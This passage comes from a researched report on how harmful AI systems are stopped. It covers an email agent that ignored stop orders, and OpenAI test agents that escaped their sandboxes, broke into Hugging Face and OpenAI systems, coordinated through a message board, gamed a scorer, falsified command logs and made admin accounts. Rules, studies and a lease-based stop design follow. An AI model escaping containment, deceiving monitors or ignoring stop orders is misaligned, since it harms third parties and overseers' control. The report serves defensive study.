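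Yue gave this explanation herself, writing that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, presents it as her belief. It is plausible and would explain why the problem did not appear in the toy inbox, but only the text of the compaction summary could confirm it. The agent's own account is weak evidence because it may have been agreeing with what Yue had just written. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent afterwards that it had deleted emails without her approval, and it replied "I violated it" and promised that this would not happen again. The promise did not change how the harness compacts a conversation.

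Compaction normally replaces the oldest text first, so it can explain the missing approval, because that instruction was old by the time the inbox filled the context window. The stop orders were the newest messages in the chat, so they probably failed for a different reason. However, both the approval rule and the stop orders were text that the model had to read and follow.

### Warnings before the July intrusion

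In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated, and without some of the safeguards its products have, to measure the models' full ability. The agents got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

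OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer.

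OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI does not explain why in its technical report. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so the staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working normally.

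On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the shared service fail. Responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and closed the weakness they had found. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service.

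Like Petro Rabigh's engineers in June 2017, OpenAI restarted too early. Its responders had found only one of the causes. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand that agents in separate tests were working together. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

### How Hugging Face shut the agents out

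The agents broke into Hugging Face on Saturday 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC the next day, a large share of them stopped running at the same time, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. Nobody has identified that process. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

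Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in. It also asked Modal, a cloud computing company, to shut the agents out of a customer's sandbox they were using as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company still did not know which model was behind the attack. It did not need to know this to cut off the agents' access, because revoked credentials stop working for anyone who holds them.

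This stop protected Hugging Face but left the agents running at OpenAI, since only an agent's operator can shut it down. One agent took the errors it now received as a sign that the service was overloaded and planned to wait. Over the following week, others turned to OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face's responders also depended on outside companies. They first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. The responders then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

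### Five and a half hours on 19 July

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on its internal network. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later.

The agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems in that interval. At 14:43 they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a central store. These included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, and responders deleted it only at 00:55 the next day, seven hours after they had begun stopping the runs.

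Whether slow detection caused most of the delay depends on the starting point. Counting from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, they had been outside their limits for 11 days and 17½ hours when the first runs stopped. All but about five and a half hours of that time (98%) passed before the July alert, so by this count detection seems to have been the main problem. But the agents had first taken administrator control of the shared service on 26 June, and an alert reached responders the next day. Counting from 26 June, detection took about a day, and most of the delay came after the decision not to stop.

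Ending the runs did not remove what the agents had built. Early on 20 July, responders stopped six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. These leftovers were dangerous because other agents could use them. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access.

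OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. From this reply, OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day.

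### Shutting down a family of models

Over the next ten days, OpenAI extended the stop from the running tests to the evaluation, then to the research model and related models. The table starts with Hugging Face's own stop.

| Date | What stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 July | The agents' access to Hugging Face | The agents, running at OpenAI |
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC | New launches; accounts and programs that agents had created |
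| 20 July | All new ExploitGym launches; the agents' accounts; most network access from the test environment | The research models in other work |
| By 23 July | All reported workloads of the research model family | At least one unidentified checkpoint |
| 25 July | All training and inference related to the research model and its derivatives | The same checkpoint |
| 29 July | The remaining checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's products |

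Someone can restart a test a minute after its run is stopped, so on 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. The models were still available for other experiments. Anyone with suitable computers and a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the model family's weights and received reports that all the family's workloads had stopped.

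The report does not explain why training and inference (running a trained model) were still going on two days later. The order of 25 July may have covered derivative models, which OpenAI had built from the research model, or work that the earlier reports had missed. OpenAI could shut down only the copies it knew about, and its first search certainly missed a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) that was easy to overlook because it was rarely used. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model, and it shut down the checkpoint the next day. The two accounts need not conflict, because the announcement was about one model and the checkpoint belonged to its wider family.

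OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol in service although its agents had also taken part. The company defended this decision with a new test in which its ordinary product harness and instructions made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This is a reasonable argument for treating the product differently from the bare model, but it also means that safety depends on the harness and instructions staying in place.

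OpenAI's response to the incident went beyond the models involved. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had stopped some aspects of training. On 26 August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, was still on hold. Other research was slowly resuming under new controls.

### OpenAI's new rules for stopping

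Most of the new rules rely on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes while it works. OpenAI had already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on the evaluations in this incident. When a monitor flags a problem, OpenAI now aims to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

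| Measure | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
| Alerts that page staff about dangerous actions | In use |
| Pause after 30 minutes unless the alert is false | In force for the most severe alerts |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers a page | In development |
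| Halting evaluations by workload, agent or evaluation type | In development |
| Fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems | Long-term goal |

OpenAI set no public completion dates for the unfinished measures. Automatic termination would work like a dead-man system, because it would trigger if staff did not respond. Halting by type would let responders end all runs of one evaluation at once instead of finding each one, provided the tool's records include every run.

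Under the new pause rule, a severe alert stops the work unless someone can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule would have helped in June only if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe. In August, OpenAI was still developing the framework for deciding which alerts are severe, and it had not settled who may stop a run or who may approve a restart.

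If both steps take as long as the targets allow, a pause comes an hour after the system flags the problem. On 19 July that would have been soon enough to prevent much of the damage, since a pause at 13:03 would have come 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the agents could work faster than that. On 11 July they first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC and had shared working credentials with one another by 05:04, 26 minutes later. A pause an hour after the first theft would have come too late to stop the agents from sharing those credentials, though well before they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07.

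According to OpenAI, the monitoring it had in August would have paged its staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have left time for both 30-minute steps. However, OpenAI had made the monitors better at recognising the types of behaviour seen in this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how early they would catch a different kind of attack.

False alarms could weaken the rule over time. Suppose the monitors raise ten severe alerts a week, nine of them false, and staff can clear seven of the false ones within half an hour. The other two would still interrupt research every week. Researchers whose experiments are delayed may then press for looser alert thresholds, much as engineers at Taum Sauk, tired of needless pump stops, weakened the backup until it could no longer stop the pumps.

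OpenAI is also training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that gave up on these tasks would have had less reason to look for a way out. The training could reduce how often people need to stop an agent, but it cannot replace a stop mechanism because it works only if the model behaves as trained.

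### Independent controls against many agents

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" to prevent, detect and limit an attack. An agent would then have to defeat all of them at once. The company also warned that models may attack the controls, which also need protection.

In July, the controls relied on too many shared components. The test agents had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a software service that did, so control of that service gave them a route to the internet. The central secrets store was another shared weakness because it held credentials for both ordinary systems and the security tool. OpenAI is now putting high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the whole group of machines. It is also adding controls to stop an agent from changing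 its own network limits.

Even independent controls can fail if enough agents try to get past them. Suppose two controls fail independently and each stops an agent 99 times in 100. One agent then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past both. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and through the message board an agent that succeeded could help many others. Cutting off communication between agents therefore also helps contain them.

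The monitors are not fully independent of the agents either, because they rely on records of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw to falsify these records affected the logs that its monitors or automated graders read. But Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they reviewed, in which agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. Both findings could be true if OpenAI's monitors don't read the same records it gave the researchers.

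The falsified entries that the researchers found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and the researchers saw little effort by the agents to alter their written reasoning. The agents often described their plans openly there, so a monitor that read this reasoning could have caught them. An agent that expected such a monitor might write less openly.

### What the investigations left out

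OpenAI limited the outside investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the researchers concentrated on the last week of that period. They did not assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The period ended six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs, so the public account of what it stopped between 19 and 29 July, and how completely, comes from OpenAI. The company said that CrowdStrike and other advisers had helped to validate its findings.

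Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could not query the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They warned that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and that they could not rule out deception by it, since it had taken part in the incident.

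A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that its method "would fail catastrophically" in a more serious case. Another replied that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back when their data proved insufficient. The researchers praised the access as an excellent precedent, but their agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse under other conditions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine the underlying causes of such incidents.

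Within days, OpenAI faced growing calls to disclose more, as Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. The technical report appeared a month later, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it omitted the exact prompt OpenAI had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill this gap. They found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended weakness in its target, so the agents were not simply following a vague request.

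Forlini also criticised OpenAI's monitoring for failing to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* quotes the security veteran Jake Williams, who objected to treating the incident mainly as evidence of the models' skill. He said a model that could do these things "was not fully contained in a sandbox" and called this a control failure. The models' skill and the weak controls both contributed, since the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI had left within their reach.

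The technical report also does not explain why OpenAI took five and a half hours on 19 July to begin stopping the runs. If staff spent that time tracing the alert to ExploitGym, faster investigation would help. If they spent it deciding whether to act, the new pause rule would help, and if they were looking for a way to end the runs, the unfinished shutdown tools would.

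## What laws require, and how often harmful AI systems are stopped

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no US law written for AI required OpenAI to be able to stop them. Investment firms that trade by algorithm in the European Union are already required to be able to stop their trading software. That software decides by itself what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and it can send thousands of orders before anyone notices a mistake.

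### The kill function in algorithmic trading

The EU's regulation for algorithmic trading firms has an article headed *Kill functionality*, which requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so it can stop one faulty program and leave the rest running.

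ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a trading firm to use a mix of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision can withdraw every order at once. Where one button controls a whole system, the guidance calls for gradual procedures, because a sudden mass withdrawal could disrupt the market. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is not binding, adds that a firm should be able to suspend outsourced algorithms without the supplier's consent.

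The American broker Knight Capital shows why the ability to stop matters. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. In July 2012 Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, Power Peg, which was still on the missed server. Power Peg divided a large order into small ones and stopped when a counter showed the large order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg.

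On 1 August the eighth server therefore kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating when the market opened, but their monitoring tool could not block orders. Technicians looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC criticised Knight for not giving its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

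Knight had to block new orders as well as cancel unexecuted ones, because its servers would have sent more. Cancelling also could not reverse the millions of orders that had already become trades. A US rule already required brokers to have automatic limits on their orders. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares collected, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule.

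### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), a provider must let the person overseeing such a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The organisation using the system (the "deployer") must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

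These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The legal scholar Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. Designers of factory machines can find much of this detail in the emergency-stop standards, but he found no equivalent for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, offers only guidance on returning to an earlier version and turning features off. The gap matters more for an agent that has made half of a set of linked payments than for a program that ranks job applications, where it matters little because the program can simply stop.

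Public authorities cannot use the stop button themselves, but national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to dealing with a generally unsafe product than to stopping an agent that is already doing damage.

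### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, user or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" if people's lives or bodies are in imminent danger. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

But the law does not require anyone to build the shutdown function. The science minister can only recommend it, so a company could receive a request it has no technical means to carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the central government, with no institution dedicated to using it, would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. It mentions the emergency shutdown only in a provision on research funding.

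### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House on 23 July 2026 that would require a shutdown capability and let the government order its use. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill's targets as the most powerful AI systems. The sponsor's posted draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), dated 13 July, covers systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

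Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days. The draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
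- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records and confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would verify that it had. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

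TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face incident as support for the bill. But the draft predates OpenAI's disclosure by eight days, and it fits the incident poorly. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, though the government could argue that the test ended when they left the sandbox. The draft covers companies that make their technology available to others, but most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI never intended to release. The Secretary could widen the definition of a covered company by rule, but not the definition of an incident.

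DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) noted that the government would still rely on profit-driven companies to cooperate with a shutdown, and that future models might learn to bypass a switch. TechRepublic pointed out that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that depend on the model. The draft partly addresses this by directing the Secretary to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when setting the rules. Perez objects that the Secretary could act only after an incident has occurred, not when one is imminent, and that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting the system.

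By early October 2026 the bill was in a House subcommittee and Moran was its only cosponsor. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

### Seven binding provisions among forty instruments

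Perez surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something.

| Instrument | Main provision for stopping |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Built-in stop; deployers must suspend risky use; authorities can order withdrawal |
| Korea's informatization law | Agencies can request an emergency shutdown |
| Korea's AI law | The minister can order a company to end a violation |
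| Vietnam's AI law | After a serious incident, companies must fix, suspend or recall the system; authorities can require suspension |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers must stop generating illegal content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content |

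Only the EU's AI Act, Korea's informatization law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The other laws provide for ending a service, a use or a violation. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe when to delay or withhold a model, but not how to halt one that is already running.

Even a strict legal duty on one company might not be enough to stop an agent whose parts belong to different firms, and Perez found no law that requires those firms to coordinate a stop. A trading firm can stop its trading more easily because it can withdraw its own orders. The EU's AI Act also leaves the deployer to judge whether a system is risky, although the provider usually knows more about it.

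### How often something stops a harmful AI system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled disagreements himself or by rules he had fixed in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

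In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew it in 76 cases, government agencies halted it in 58 (including the US grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX), courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. An automatic cutoff, the closest thing to a kill switch, worked in only 32.

The 80% figure is not the share of all dangerous malfunctions that go unstopped, because the database collects things that went wrong and is less likely to include stops that prevented harm. The figure also depends on what counts as a stop. A shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child did not count, because the harm was already complete, but Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian did.

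Perez found that in 340 of the 972 cases, someone had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was lacking. Courts, for example, used the COMPAS software to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Switching it off was easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016, the technology to recognise the danger and stop in time did not yet exist.

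| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of harm** | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **Type of system** | | | |
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez acknowledges that the split between missing authority and missing technology depends heavily on one classification rule. He told the models to classify cases of deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as lacking legal authority, although he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those 249 counted as missing technology instead, the overall share that lacked authority would fall from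 80% to about 41%.

The finding for agentic systems does not have that problem, but it rests on only 35 incidents. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents, so the study offers little evidence about how to stop agents like those at OpenAI. The Hugging Face incident happened after the database snapshot. Perez found just two cases of a system resisting a stop: a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer, and the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into its answers despite its operators' first corrections.

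The coding adds further uncertainty. The models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perez also checked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The sample was too selective to give an overall error rate, but it shows that both models can make the same mistake.

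Agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic systems. This might be because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous, but the study does not show which.

### The June 2026 withdrawal and the case for a government power

The US government has already caused a large shutdown of AI models without a law designed for that purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

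Perez recounts that the government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company then trained a filter that blocked the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

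Supporters of a shutdown power argue that companies should not be the only judges of their own models. Companies have the best evidence about a model's dangers, but they lose money when they stop it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said powerful models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Government review before release is currently voluntary, and DW notes that it would not stop a model during testing.

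The June withdrawal shows that stopping a system can also do harm. An order aimed at foreign users also cut off Americans, because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. The EU's trading rule reduces the risk of overly broad stops by requiring firms to identify who is behind each trading order. Anthropic's later filter suggests that the weakness was real, but not that it justified withdrawing the models. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the stop was wrongful.

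The evidence needed for a shutdown order depends partly on how long the order lasts. Suppose a shutdown costs users $10 million a day and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the danger is real. A 19-day shutdown costs $190 million and is worthwhile only if the danger is more than 19% likely to be real. A two-day shutdown costs $20 million, which lowers the threshold to 2%. Fast review therefore lets a government act on weaker evidence at a tolerable cost. Perez proposes that orders state their reasons, expire after a short period unless the government shows they are still needed, and set conditions for resuming service.

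The power to shut down a system also gives attackers a new target. If a system obeys anyone who plausibly claims authority, someone impersonating an official could switch off a service that hospitals or banks rely on. Perez therefore wants companies to verify who sent a command and whether that person is authorized to give it.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The draft AI Kill Switch Act would supply part of that process, but it probably would not have authorised the June order, because a known way around safeguards is not by itself one of the four incidents it covers. The draft would also leave in place the export-control powers that the government used instead.

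## What the cases have in common, and a stop design for AI agents

In the ten cases below, a stop failed or people could not use it. The Camry row gives the plaintiffs' experts' account, which Toyota disputed. The last row covers a second OpenAI incident, from September 2026.

| Case | What had to stop | What the stop path shared with it | What failed | How the fault stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
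| Toyota Camry | Engine power after a software task died | The fail-safes ran inside the same task | The fail-safes died with the task, and the watchdog missed it | The car kept no record of software failures |
| Lexus ES 350 | An engine with a trapped pedal | The engine supplied the vacuum for the brakes | The brakes weakened, and drivers did not know to hold the button | A brief press worked in a parked car |
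| Boeing 737 MAX | Automatic nose-down trim | The same switches cut the software's trim and the pilots' electric trim | The hand wheel was too heavy to turn | The wheel turned easily at low speed |
| Taum Sauk | A reservoir's pumps | Programmable controllers | The probes hung above the lowest part of the wall | Tests wetted the probes but ignored their height |
| Deepwater Horizon | Oil and gas from a well | The drill pipe, which lay partly outside the blades' reach | A battery, a valve's wiring and the cutting ram | Weekly tests used a different hydraulic circuit |
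| Petro Rabigh | A chemical process in an emergency | The network and the engineers' workstation | A key in the wrong position let intruders alter the controllers | The first shutdown looked like a hardware fault |
| Knight Capital | Faulty trading software | No automatic stop existed | The account's limit had no connection to trading | Nobody had retested an old function |
| Summer Yue's inbox | An agent deleting email | The chat and the model | The agent kept working after stop orders | A small trial inbox had caused no trouble |
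| OpenAI, June and July 2026 | Agents in a hacking test | A software service and a store of credentials | Staff let a suspicious run continue, and later restarted too early | Suspicious traffic is normal in such a test |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A training run | Not public | Automatic termination did not work | Staff were unsure whether the run had stopped |

The September incident was an early test of the rules OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 20 September, an internal research model that OpenAI was training on a search task reached the internet from a restricted environment. OpenAI says its most serious type of alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first received an outside reply, and someone began to examine it three minutes later. Software should have ended the run automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it had stopped. Someone eventually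 ended it by hand. Stopping the agent took 2.5 hours, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls the incident a kill switch failure. OpenAI also found that one of its monitors had excluded that training environment. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI had made since July were not enough.

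### Where the cases differ

Shared parts explain the Lexus's weak brakes, the intruders' route into Petro Rabigh and Yue's useless stop orders, but not all of the failures. A more independent controller would not have lowered the Taum Sauk probes, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped the suspicious run in June if they had decided to.

The failures also occurred at different points between the trigger and the safe state. At Taum Sauk, the trigger came too late. On the Deepwater Horizon, the captain hesitated to disconnect, and a flat battery in the blue pod then disabled one stop path. The 737 MAX pilots decided quickly and their switches worked, but stopping the trim did not leave the aircraft in a safe state. A design that protects only the connection between the button and the machine would leave most of these problems unsolved.

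The hidden faults have more in common, because each system had seemed to work before it failed. At Taum Sauk and on the Deepwater Horizon, the protection had passed tests that left out what mattered in the emergency. The Lexus button and Yue's agent had worked well in easier conditions.

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an office agent can usually stop at any moment without injuring anyone, so a false stop does much less harm. However, an AI agent may study its protections in order to defeat them, which someone did in only one of the ten cases, Petro Rabigh. All ten cases are failures that became public, so they show ways in which a stop can fail, but not how often each occurs or which precaution would prevent the most harm.

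### A refund agent and a stop command outside it

A retailer might use an agent to handle complaints. It reads customers' emails, corrects orders in a database and pays refunds through a payment company. A parent agent divides the work among four sub-agents. At busy times all five agents, including the parent, each make one request a second to the email, database or payment system, for a total of five actions a second.

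The stop design adds three ordinary programs, none of which contains the agent's model. Staff use a control service to stop and restart the agent. A credential service issues the temporary passes (tokens) the agent needs to access each system. A monitor checks the agent's work. All three run on separate computers, under accounts the agent cannot open with its tokens.

The stop command goes from an employee's phone or computer to the control service without entering the agent's conversation or passing through the harness. This design responds to the case of Yue's inbox, where her typed orders relied on the model to carry them out and she had to run to another computer to end the processes. The control service stops the agent mainly by withdrawing the agent's tokens, though it also ends the agent's processes.

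Perez points out that this works whatever the model writes, because the program that carries out the model's requests is conventional software that conventional measures can stop. For example, Hugging Face revoked stolen credentials in July without knowing which model was using them.

The credential service should be able to withdraw one kind of access at a time, because staff will press a stop button sooner if it doesn't halt the whole department. The code-hosting company GitHub's emergency revocation used to cancel all of a user's credentials at once. In *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026), GitHub announced that administrators could now choose which type to cancel. The retailer could similarly stop refunds while the agent continued to look up orders.

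The agent must not be able to read the credential service's own keys. In July, OpenAI's central store held credentials for its security tool alongside those for ordinary systems, and the agents read them.

### Leases that expire unless a monitor renews them

Blocking an agent from getting new tokens does not cancel the ones it already has. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, describes a manual kill switch for AI agents in which an administrator blocks new tokens by disabling the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent's old tokens still work until they expire or someone revokes them.

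The retailer therefore gives its agent a lease, a permission that runs out unless the monitor renews it:

1. The credential service issues tokens that are valid for 60 seconds.
2. Every second, the monitor checks the agent's work and, if all is well, extends the lease to a full 60 seconds.
3. When an employee orders a stop or a check fails, the monitor stops renewing.
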